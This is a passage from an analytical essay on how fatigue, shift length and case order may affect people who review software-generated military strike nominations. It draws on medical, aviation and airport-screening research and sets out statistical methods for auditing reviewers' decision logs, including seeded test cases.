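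By then, software had raised the number of slides a person could examine. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, regulators approved the first image-assisted device in 2003 with a maximum of 200 slides a day, and a second five years later with a maximum of 170. At 200 slides in eight hours, the average falls to 2.4 minutes per slide. That may be reasonable if the software does much of the searching, but as with Maven, the time saved went at least partly into handling more cases.

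Caps on the number of cases do not transfer easily from one job to another. European mammography guidelines from 2006 warned that performance worsens after 30 to 40 minutes. Backmann and colleagues explain that this implies batches of no more than 120 at 20 to 30 seconds a case, and that the advice rests mainly on expert opinion. The 120 assumes the fastest pace and the longest session. A reader who takes 30 seconds a case and stops after 30 minutes would finish 60, and a strike reviewer who takes five minutes a file would finish eight in 40 minutes.

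Administrative judges have often had minimum quotas instead. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration asked the judges who decide disability claims to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. In 2018 the Justice Department told immigration judges to complete 700 cases a year, or about three per working day. It also counted how often a higher body sent their decisions back, which gave them some reason not to rush. A strike reviewer with a minimum quota would have no such check, because people approved as targets cannot appeal.

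A targeting unit could also recheck a sample of its approvals, as laboratories do with negative slides. Before reporting results, laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that a screener has called negative, including some from higher-risk patients. A negative slide corresponds to an approved nomination, since both mean that the person saw nothing wrong. If a unit approves 950 nominations a day, rechecking 10% of them at five minutes each would take about eight hours, far less time than a second review of every case. But it would leave nine out of ten false approvals unchecked, so its main use would be to show which reviewers or kinds of case need attention.

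### Shift length, nights and sleep

Limits on working hours address a different problem from limits on viewing time, because a reviewer who takes a break every 20 minutes can still be dangerously short of sleep. The table gives the main limits in three US rules. The airline rule dates from 2012 and the nuclear rule from 2008. The air traffic controller rule is older.

| Workers | Longest period of work | Rest |
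|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, two-pilot crew | 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on the start time and number of flights | 10 hours before duty, with a chance to sleep for 8; 30 hours off in any week |
| Air traffic controllers | Normally 10 hours in a row | At least 8 hours after 10 hours of work; 24 hours off in any week |
| Nuclear plant staff in key jobs | 16 hours in any 24, and 72 in any week | Normally 10 hours between shifts; 34 hours off in any nine days |

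The airline and nuclear rules draw on research into sleep and the body clock as well as on accidents. In an experiment published by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues in 2003, people who spent only six hours a night in bed for two weeks eventually did about as badly on an attention test as people who had missed a whole night's sleep. The six-hour group largely failed to notice how impaired they were. A reviewer's own sense of being fit to continue is therefore a poor safeguard late in a long campaign.

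Tests of attention do not measure judgment, and experienced people may cope with night work better than laboratory volunteers. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues examined about four million decisions by 1,437 airport screeners. Compared with ordinary morning shifts, the false alarm rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on shifts that started between 3:00 and 5:59. These differences are small relative to the overall rate of 14%. The share of fake weapons detected did not differ reliably.

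These screeners worked under protective rules. They typically watched images for about 20 minutes before rotating, and national rules required 48 hours off after three consecutive night or early shifts. The researchers had no record of how long anyone had slept. The study's reassuring results therefore apply to well-managed night work and can't be extended to reviewers on a tenth consecutive night shift.

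The screeners became slightly more willing to raise an alarm on night shifts, while mammogram readers become less willing to do so during a long session. If strike reviewers showed both tendencies, the two could cancel out in a unit's overall rejection rate, so the unit would need to examine hours awake and time in the session separately.

Riz à Porta and colleagues mention a three-minute reaction test that could show whether someone is fit for duty. In a simulated night shift, the test predicted changes in how well people screened baggage. A targeting unit could use it before each shift to find reviewers who are too sleepy to work, but it would not identify an alert reviewer who approves everything.

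### Rotation and a second reviewer

Rotation gives people a rest from the screen while keeping them at work. Speed and colleagues report that American screeners spent about an hour away from the X-ray between sessions. Inspectors in other fields often look continuously for only 5 to 15 minutes, because their work includes other tasks. Strike reviewers may lose these pauses when software gathers the evidence for them and leaves them with a steady flow of decisions. Spending part of each hour on another task, such as updating the no-strike list, would restore some variety and might also remove errors from the queue.

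Rotation can prevent what one reviewer has just learned from reaching the next. Someone who has found that a map is out of date may leave the desk before the next site from that map appears, and the replacement may approve it. A handover would need to list any source that has produced an invalid nomination. Rotation also does not make up for lost sleep, especially if the job the reviewer rotates to is at another screen.

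A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. In Backmann and colleagues' Norwegian data, two readers examined each mammogram, and 1,793 cancers were missed by one reader but flagged by the other. These made up about a quarter of the roughly 7,100 cancers found in screening. With only one reader, about half of those 1,793 would have been missed.

The two-curve model shows why this can be better than telling one reviewer to be stricter. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 1.25, who catches 60% of invalid nominations and rejects 11% of valid ones. If a second reviewer with the same ability judges every nomination independently, and either can reject it, together they catch

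1 − 0.40² = 84%

of the invalid nominations and reject 20% of the valid ones. A single reviewer who lowered the criterion far enough to catch 84% would reject about 30% of the valid ones.

This calculation treats the two reviewers' mistakes as unrelated, which is too optimistic. If nothing in the file reveals the error, both are likely to approve the nomination. A third or fourth reviewer would not help, but a new satellite image might. Reviewers who share a commander, a training course and a belief that the software is reliable will also tend to miss the same things.

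The second reviewer adds least when they know the first verdict, and Backmann and colleagues suspect that someone had sometimes alerted Norwegian readers to suspicious cases. A targeting unit could hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded their own. It would also need a rule for disagreements. English centres send them to arbitration, but if the arbitrator is a commander who wants more targets, they may overturn most of the extra rejections.

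### What a limit costs in staff

Suppose a unit receives 1,000 nominations a day and each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on them. The rest of the shift goes on breaks, briefings and handovers. The number of reviewers needed is

nominations × minutes per nomination / (60 × 6),

rounded up. The last column assumes that a separate team judges every nomination a second time.

| Time per nomination | Reviewing hours a day | Reviewers needed | With a second reviewer |
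|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 14 | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 84 | 168 |

These figures are the number of people needed each day. If everyone works five days out of seven, a unit that allows five minutes per nomination needs about 20 reviewers on staff, and one that allows 30 minutes needs about 117. Two independent reviews of 20 seconds each would take only two people, but neither would likely have time to find much.

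If all 20 or so people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell reviewed nominations for six hours a day, each of 1,000 daily nominations would get a little over seven minutes. At 5,000 a day, the capacity Manson reports for Maven with language models, each would get 86 seconds. Both figures are too high, because the cell also had to match targets to weapons and coordinate the strikes.

The same arithmetic applies to limits on batch size. Suppose five reviewers share 1,000 nominations a day, so that each reviewer has six hours to judge 200, or 108 seconds per nomination. To keep them fresh, the unit caps batches at 25 and requires a 10-minute break between batches. Each reviewer now spends 70 minutes on breaks but still has 200 nominations to judge, so the time per nomination falls to 87 seconds. The reviewers get more rest but have to work faster, and pace is what seemed to harm detection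 at the airports. Adding a sixth reviewer would bring the time back to 108 seconds.

A daily cap without a limit on pace has a similar weakness, since a reviewer allowed 100 nominations a day could approve them all in 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. The slide rule prevents this by tying the number of cases to the hours worked. At its rate of 12.5 an hour, a reviewer could judge 75 nominations in six hours, and 1,000 nominations would again require 14 people.

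A minimum time per file does not ensure that reviewers read the file, because they can open it and wait until they are allowed to answer. In the laboratory, making people wait before they answered did not help them find rare targets. The unit has to give reviewers enough time to read and avoid rewarding those who finish early.

If no more reviewers are available, the commander can delay some nominations or raise the score the software requires to nominate a target. The military would miss some valid targets, but that may be better than reviews too short to catch mistakes.

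### Urgent strikes

Militaries already set limits of this kind for aircrew. The US Air Force, for example, normally requires at least 12 hours off before a flight duty period. The public accounts of Lavender and Maven mention no comparable limit on target reviewers' hours, viewing time or nominations per shift. Such limits may exist in classified or local orders, but outsiders cannot check whether they are adequate or followed.

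Commanders object to caps because a missile launcher may be visible for only a few minutes, and delaying a strike when the reviewer has reached a quota could let the launcher kill the people it is about to fire on. This objection is serious enough to justify exceptions for urgent cases, but it is a weaker argument against having any cap, because most targets are less urgent, such as a barracks that will usually still be there the next day.

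Urgent nominations could go to the front of the queue. If a unit spreads 1,000 five-minute reviews evenly over 24 hours, three or four reviewers are working at any moment and one of them finishes a case about every 86 seconds. An urgent nomination would therefore wait less than a minute and a half, on average, before its review began. Keeping one rested reviewer free would remove that wait, but the unit would have to pay someone who is sometimes idle.

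The nuclear rule is a possible model for handling emergencies that exceed this capacity. It allowed a plant to waive the limits on hours when necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety or security, but a supervisor first had to assess the tired worker face to face. A military could similarly let a named officer extend a reviewer's shift for a particular strike and record the reason.

The exception could become the normal procedure. Going by General Caine's figures, nearly a third of the targets in the Iran campaign were dynamic, and a unit under pressure might label many more of its nominations urgent. The unit should therefore track how often it uses the exception. If reviewers exceed the cap every day, the unit has too few of them to allow enough time for reading, even if it classes each day as an emergency.

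## Finding order and fatigue effects in decision logs

A military could use its own records to check whether order or fatigue affects its reviewers. An auditor would need every verdict in sequence, including rejections, and some nominations whose correct verdict is known.

### What to record

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Separate strict people from strict moments |
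| Time opened and time decided | Measure pace, find gaps and put the cases in order |
| Place in session | Follow the rejection rate after a break |
| Time since last break and since start of shift | Tell a long stretch at the screen from a long day |
| Machine score and software version | Compare nominations that looked equally strong to the software |
| Evidence opened | Find approvals given without a look at the intelligence |
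| Verdict | Count approvals, rejections and requests for more intelligence |
| Later finding | Check verdicts against what investigators learned |

The log should also record why a case came up when it did (for example, because someone marked it urgent) and whether the reviewer could see a colleague's verdict. A reviewer may open a document without reading it, so the evidence field is more useful for finding careless approvals than for confirming careful ones.

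Errors and missing data can limit the use of decision logs, as airport records show. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 decisions, made over two years, on bags into which software had inserted a fake weapon. Some entries put a screener's rate at 86 bags a minute, and some sessions seemed to run on because people had forgotten to log out. The study excluded about 4% of the decisions for reasons like these. The system had not recorded false alarms or the time spent on harmless bags, so the study could not determine whether screeners became less willing to raise an alarm.

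If reviewers do not log out for breaks, an auditor has to infer breaks from gaps between decisions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tried five definitions of a break, from a gap of more than 10 minutes to one of more than eight hours, and found the same decline in recalls with each. Results from a targeting log might depend more on the definition, since a 10-minute gap could be a rest or a phone call about a strike.

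### The basic regression

The auditor can extend the regression that Chen and colleagues used:

R(t) = b₀ + b₁ × R(t−1) + b₂ × P(t) + b₃ × H(t) + controls + error.

R(t) is 1 if the reviewer rejects nomination t and 0 if they approve it. P(t) is the nomination's place in the session, and H(t) is how many hours the reviewer has been on shift. A b₁ of −0.03 would mean that reviewers are 3 percentage points less likely to reject a nomination if they rejected the previous one than if they approved it. The controls should include the machine score, the type of target, the source of the intelligence, the urgency, the hour of the day and the reviewer's usual strictness.

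A decision's place in the session and the reviewer's hours on shift rise together, so the regression can separate them only if breaks fall at different points in the shift. Hours on shift are just as hard to separate from the time of day if everyone starts at eight. Staggered shifts help because tired and fresh reviewers then draw from the same queue at the same time, as the Swedish nurses did.

The possible causes predict different signs, and some need an extra term in the regression.

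| Mechanism | Term to examine | Expected effect on rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Previous verdict was a rejection | Fewer |
| Contrast | Previous file was doubtful | Fewer |
| Assimilation | Previous file was doubtful | More |
| Narrow bracketing | Many rejections so far that day | Fewer |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few invalid nominations recently | Fewer |
| Concept change | Few invalid nominations recently | More |
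| Drift within a session | Later place in session | Fewer, if reviewers resemble mammogram readers |
| Decision fatigue | Later place, or more hours on shift | Depends on which verdict is easier |

Using the last two verdicts instead of one gives a finer test. Under the gambler's fallacy, as Chen and colleagues describe it, reviewers should be least likely to reject after two rejections. They should be a little more likely to reject if only the latest verdict was a rejection, more likely again if only the earlier one was, and most likely after two approvals.

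Testing this many predictions makes a false positive more likely. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one when there is no real effect. Andersson and colleagues consider this kind of flexibility in analysis the main weakness of research on decision fatigue. An auditor should therefore write down the definition of a break, the main test and the expected sign before seeing any verdicts, and try the analysis on simulated data first.

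### Trends that come from the queue

If software puts the strongest nominations first, rejections will rise through the shift even if reviewers apply the same standard throughout. If urgent cases come first, reviewers may decide the early cases hastily and the later ones more carefully, which could hide the effects of tiredness. Controlling for the machine score removes only the differences that the score captures. A reviewer may notice that a photograph is old when the score does not reflect its age, and the regression will attribute any effect on the verdict to a change in the reviewer.

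Reviewers may also end a session just before a long case. Glöckner's simulation showed that this can make approval rates fall even when the judge's standards stay the same. To prevent this, the software could assign the next file before the reviewer decides whether to take a break, and keep that file at the front of their queue. The auditor should also keep the last cases of each session in the analysis.

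The machine's error rate can also change mid-shift. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of invalid nominations and rejects 11% of valid ones. At noon the unit raises the minimum score for nomination, and the share of invalid nominations falls from 15% to 5%. The reviewer's rejection rate then falls from 18% to 13%, although their judgment is as good and as strict as before. An auditor who knew only the hour and the verdict could attribute the drop to the time of day. Comparing verdicts only within the same software version and threshold would avoid this mistake, but would not help if the intelligence feeding the software had changed.

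Earlier verdicts can also change the conditions under which later cases are reviewed, an effect economists call feedback. A reviewer might take a break after a difficult rejection, or a supervisor might give an easier batch to someone who has rejected a lot of nominations. Bonhomme (2025), in *Back to Feedback*, argues that most applied work in economics assumes there is no such feedback, often implausibly. A unit can prevent much of it by setting break times and case assignments in advance.

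### How daily averages create false alternation

Some reviewers are stricter than others, and ignoring this would bias b₁ upward. Suppose half the reviewers reject 5% of nominations and the other half reject 15%. A rejection probably came from a strict reviewer, who is also more likely to reject the next case. In the pooled log, rejections would be 2.8 percentage points more common after a rejection than after an approval, even if no verdict influenced another.

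The usual remedy is to measure each verdict against the reviewer's own average for that day, which statisticians call a fixed effect. When days are short, this makes verdicts seem to alternate even if they don't. For example, a reviewer might reject 2 of 20 nominations, at random positions. After a rejection, the other 19 cases contain one more, so the chance that the next verdict is a rejection is 1/19, or about 5%. After an approval, the other 19 cases contain both rejections, so the chance is 2/19, or about 11%. The chance of a rejection is therefore 1/19, or about 5 percentage points, lower after a rejection than after an approval, and this gap would be the same if the reviewer had rejected 8 cases or 15.

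This spurious effect is about ten times the 0.5-point drop across all the asylum decisions and larger than the 3.3-point drop in a restricted subsample of them. It also adds to any real effect. *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) gives the economist Stephen Nickell's approximation for the bias as −(1 + b)/(T − 1), where b is the true effect and T the number of periods. With 20 decisions a day, a true drop of 3 points would appear as a drop of about 8.

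*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) also explains the bias as sampling without replacement, and shows that a related mistake misled research on basketball for decades. A 1985 study had concluded that players who had just scored several times were no more likely to score again. But in 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is only 35%, so a player who scored half the time after such a run was doing better than chance. After correcting for this, Miller and Sanjurjo found significant streaks in the original data. An auditor could make the same mistake by calculating how often each reviewer approved after a run of approvals and then averaging the results.

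Adding reviewers would not reduce the bias. *xtlp* (2026), a paper on software for a related statistical method, explains that the bias depends on the length of each record, not the number of records. More records would only shrink the standard error, so with 1,000 reviewer-days of 20 decisions each, the false effect would be about seven standard errors from zero. Longer records do reduce the bias, which falls to half a point with 200 decisions a day.

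The simplest correction is to measure a reviewer's strictness from their verdicts on other days. This doesn't account for days when the reviewer was unusually strict or had an unusually bad queue, so some upward bias may remain. Another option is the split-panel jackknife, in which the auditor estimates the effect for the whole day and for each half, then doubles the whole-day estimate and subtracts the average of the half-day estimates. In the 20-decision example, this reduces the bias from about −5 points to 2 × (−1/19) + 1/9, or about +0.6 points. But the method assumes that the two halves of the day are alike, which is doubtful if reviewers tire.

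### Why approval rates cannot show accuracy

Two reviewers each receive 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid, and each rejects 100. One rejects exactly the invalid ones. The other rejects at random, so only about 10 of the rejections are correct and about 90 invalid nominations go through. Both have an approval rate of 90%.

Later findings give only a partial record of reviewers' mistakes. Investigators usually examine a strike after someone alleges harm, and they seldom check whether a man whose nomination was rejected was in fact a fighter. A log that relies on their findings therefore contains some of the mistaken approvals and almost none of the mistaken rejections. If investigators examine night strikes more closely, tired reviewers will appear to make more mistakes partly because more of their mistakes are found.

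Seeded cases, which are test items with known right answers placed unannounced in a real queue, avoid this problem. If the unit puts seeds of equal difficulty at random points in the shift, a rise in missed seeds must come from the reviewers or from chance, regardless of how the real nominations have changed.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports have the best-developed version of this idea, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image, in case the bag also holds a real weapon. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall too low.

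Screeners' scores on fake items partly predict how well they find real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 screeners over four years. It compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on the fake items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones, so scores on seeded fake items can overstate how well a unit detects real ones.

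One reason may be that some fakes are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, and 8% when the weapon was in a bag.

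Reviewers could recognize a made-up nomination just as easily, for example because it has too few intercepts or none of the usual contradictions. Archived nominations that investigators later found invalid would look more natural once the names and places were replaced, but they include only the kinds of error that someone has already discovered.

It takes many seeds to judge one person. In the airport data, about 100 fake items per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 30% of the variation in scores was still due to chance. A reliability of 0.9, which researchers recommend when a score affects someone's job, took 481 on average. At a seeding rate of 2%, a reviewer would need to judge 5,000 nominations to see 100 seeds and about 24,000 to see 481. Seeds are therefore more useful for comparing times of day across a whole unit than for deciding whom to retrain.

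An auditor can learn little about a gradual decline from very easy seeds. As the average detection rate at the airport rose above 90%, the scores distinguished less well between screeners, so the researchers recommend replacing the easiest images. A targeting unit would need subtle seeds to detect a shift in its reviewers' criterion, because obvious errors only show whether anyone is reading the files.

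### Estimating sensitivity and criterion

In the two-curve model, the auditor needs two percentages. H is the share of invalid seeds that reviewers reject, and F is the share of valid nominations that they reject. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Airports can rarely calculate F. In their trial of longer screening sessions, Buser and colleagues knew how often screeners sent bags to be searched, but not whether those bags held a forbidden item, such as a bottle of water. A targeting unit has the same difficulty, because some of the real nominations that reviewers reject should be rejected. To estimate F, the unit would have to seed confirmed valid nominations as well as invalid ones.

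Even then, d′ can mislead. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional screeners search 128 images, sometimes after being told to raise the alarm more readily. The instruction should have changed only their criterion, but d′ fell as well, probably because some weapons are much harder to see than others, which makes the curve for bags with weapons wider than the curve for harmless bags. Invalid nominations also vary in how hard they are to spot, from a wrong photograph to a phone that passed to someone else last week.

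Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating a second measure alongside d′, which allows for curves of unequal width:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

Here, s is the width of the valid curve divided by the width of the invalid one. The suggested value for baggage screening is 0.5. Nobody has published a value for target nominations, so the table uses the baggage-screening value.

| Part of shift | Invalid seeds rejected | Valid seeds rejected | Criterion | d′ | dₐ |
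|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 10% | 1.28 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Late, if reviewers become readier to approve | 75% | 5% | 1.64 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
| Late, if reviewers become less able to tell | 70% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.47 |

In the middle row, d′ suggests that the reviewers have become better at telling valid targets from invalid ones, even though they now miss a quarter of the invalid seeds instead of a fifth. The second measure barely changes, which correctly indicates that their criterion has shifted.

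### Keeping seeds away from weapons

A reviewer who misses an invalid seed has approved a strike on whatever the file describes, so a seeded nomination must never reach a weapon. Testing screeners with fake guns doesn't carry this risk, because nobody is hurt when they miss one.

A label marking a seed as a test is too weak a safeguard, because labels get lost when people copy files between systems. It would be safer for the system that assigns weapons to accept only approved nominations whose identifiers are on a separate list of live cases. Seeds would never be on that list, so a failure would delay a real strike rather than turn a test into one. Seeds should also describe invented people and use the coordinates of uninhabited places. The system should reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided, and then delete it, so that neither an analyst nor the targeting software later treats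 it as intelligence.

If the unit makes a seed by altering a real nomination, the original has to go back into the queue, as the passenger's bag does. It should probably go to a different reviewer, since the first has just seen a false version of the evidence.

Another risk is that a reviewer who suspects a strange file is a test might approve it without much thought, trusting the system to stop it. A related concern at airports is that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no fake item. A unit that cannot rule out a seeded test file reaching a weapon should run its tests on a separate copy of the queue, though reviewers would then know that nothing was at stake, and the results would be a poorer guide to their ordinary work.

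### How many cases an audit needs

Auditors usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the effect is as large as they assume, they have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The table applies this to the two halves of a shift. For the effect of the previous verdict, it uses a version for groups of unequal size. The table assumes 1,000 nominations a day, spread evenly over the shift, and a 2% seeding rate. The last two rows also assume a 10% rejection rate.

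| Effect to detect | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections fall from 10% to 8% | 3,200 nominations in each half | About a week |
| Missed seeds rise from 20% to 30% | 290 seeds in each half, or 14,500 nominations | About a month |
| Missed seeds rise from 20% to 25% | 1,090 seeds in each half, or 54,500 nominations | Nearly four months |
| Rejection 3.3 points less likely after a rejection | 5,500 consecutive pairs | About a week |
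| Rejection 1 point less likely after a rejection | 73,000 consecutive pairs | Two and a half months |

A change in the rejection rate is therefore much quicker to detect than a change in accuracy, although accuracy matters more. The unit could raise the seeding rate to 10% and finish the second test in six days, but reviewers would then spend a tenth of their time on seeded cases and might come to expect them.

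These figures are calculated as if every decision were independent. If different people work the two halves of the shift, the auditor may mistake a difference between people for an effect of the hour. With the mixture of 5% and 15% reviewers described earlier, and 100 decisions from each person, the auditor would need about 12,000 nominations in each half instead of 3,200. Comparing the same reviewers early and late avoids most of this increase.

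Order may affect decisions even if an audit finds no significant effect. An audit too small to detect a rise in missed seeds from 20% to 25% should report the range of effects consistent with its data, because a rise of that size could mean many deaths over a long campaign.

### Random order or duplicate review

Seeds measure accuracy, but a unit can test for order effects without them by shuffling the queue. In a random order, early and late cases are equally strong on average, as are cases that follow an approval and cases that follow a rejection. Shuffling takes no extra reviewing time, but the unit has to shuffle only within each level of urgency, so that a missile launcher does not wait behind a barracks.

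Shuffling can also do harm. If ten nominations depend on the same outdated map, a reviewer who sees them together may notice the pattern, while ten reviewers who see one each may not. The unit could keep related nominations together and shuffle the groups.

In duplicate review, two people judge the same nomination without seeing each other's verdict. One is randomly assigned to judge it early in a shift and the other late. Both judge the same file, so its strength cannot explain why late reviewers are more lenient on average. In the English breast screening trial, which used a similar method, one of two readers worked through the list in reverse order.

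Duplicate review also needs fewer verdicts to detect the same change. Suppose early reviewers reject 10% of nominations, late reviewers reject 8%, and the two disagree on 8% of cases. Detecting the difference would take about 1,570 nominations, each reviewed twice, for a total of 3,140 verdicts, compared with 6,400 if early and late reviewers judged different nominations. Some of the disagreements will expose false approvals before the strike. But if both reviewers approve an invalid nomination, the log records agreement and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

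A sensible combination would be to shuffle all non-urgent nominations, have a second person review perhaps one in twenty, and seed a few. If the second reviewer objects, the strike should wait, even if the second review was mainly for research.

### What militaries record, and who could check it

Public accounts of Lavender and Maven do not describe a log with the fields listed above. Such software could probably record most of them automatically, since analysts open and validate nominations on screen. It is not publicly known whether it does, or how long anyone keeps the data.

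The public rules deal mostly with other things. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. That could justify keeping such a log, but the principles don't cover reviewers' hours or the order of their cases. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from its operations. In Israel, a fact-finding body examines individual incidents for the military's chief lawyer. Both start from a strike that may have harmed someone, and neither makes the comparison across thousands of ordinary verdicts that is needed to find an order effect.

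Reviews of single strikes can also stay secret for months, as the one on the Minab school has.

A unit's own analysts could run these tests fastest, but they work for the commander whose approval rate they would be questioning. The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent and already knows Maven from its 2022 evaluation of how officials monitored the program's contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could also run the tests, as could Israel's state comptroller, who has authority to audit the military. All of them would need the raw log, because a summary of approval rates would not show the order of the verdicts.

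Secrecy is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because most of these tests do not require a target's name, location or intelligence file. An outside statistician could work with a table of reviewer codes, times, each case's position in the session, rough machine scores, verdicts and seed results. If the military objected that the table would reveal how many nominations it processes, it could release a random sample of sessions instead. The sessions would need to be complete, because sampling individual verdicts would separate each decision from the one before it.

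The auditor should also control the seeds. If the commander knows which cases are tests, the reviewers may soon know as well.
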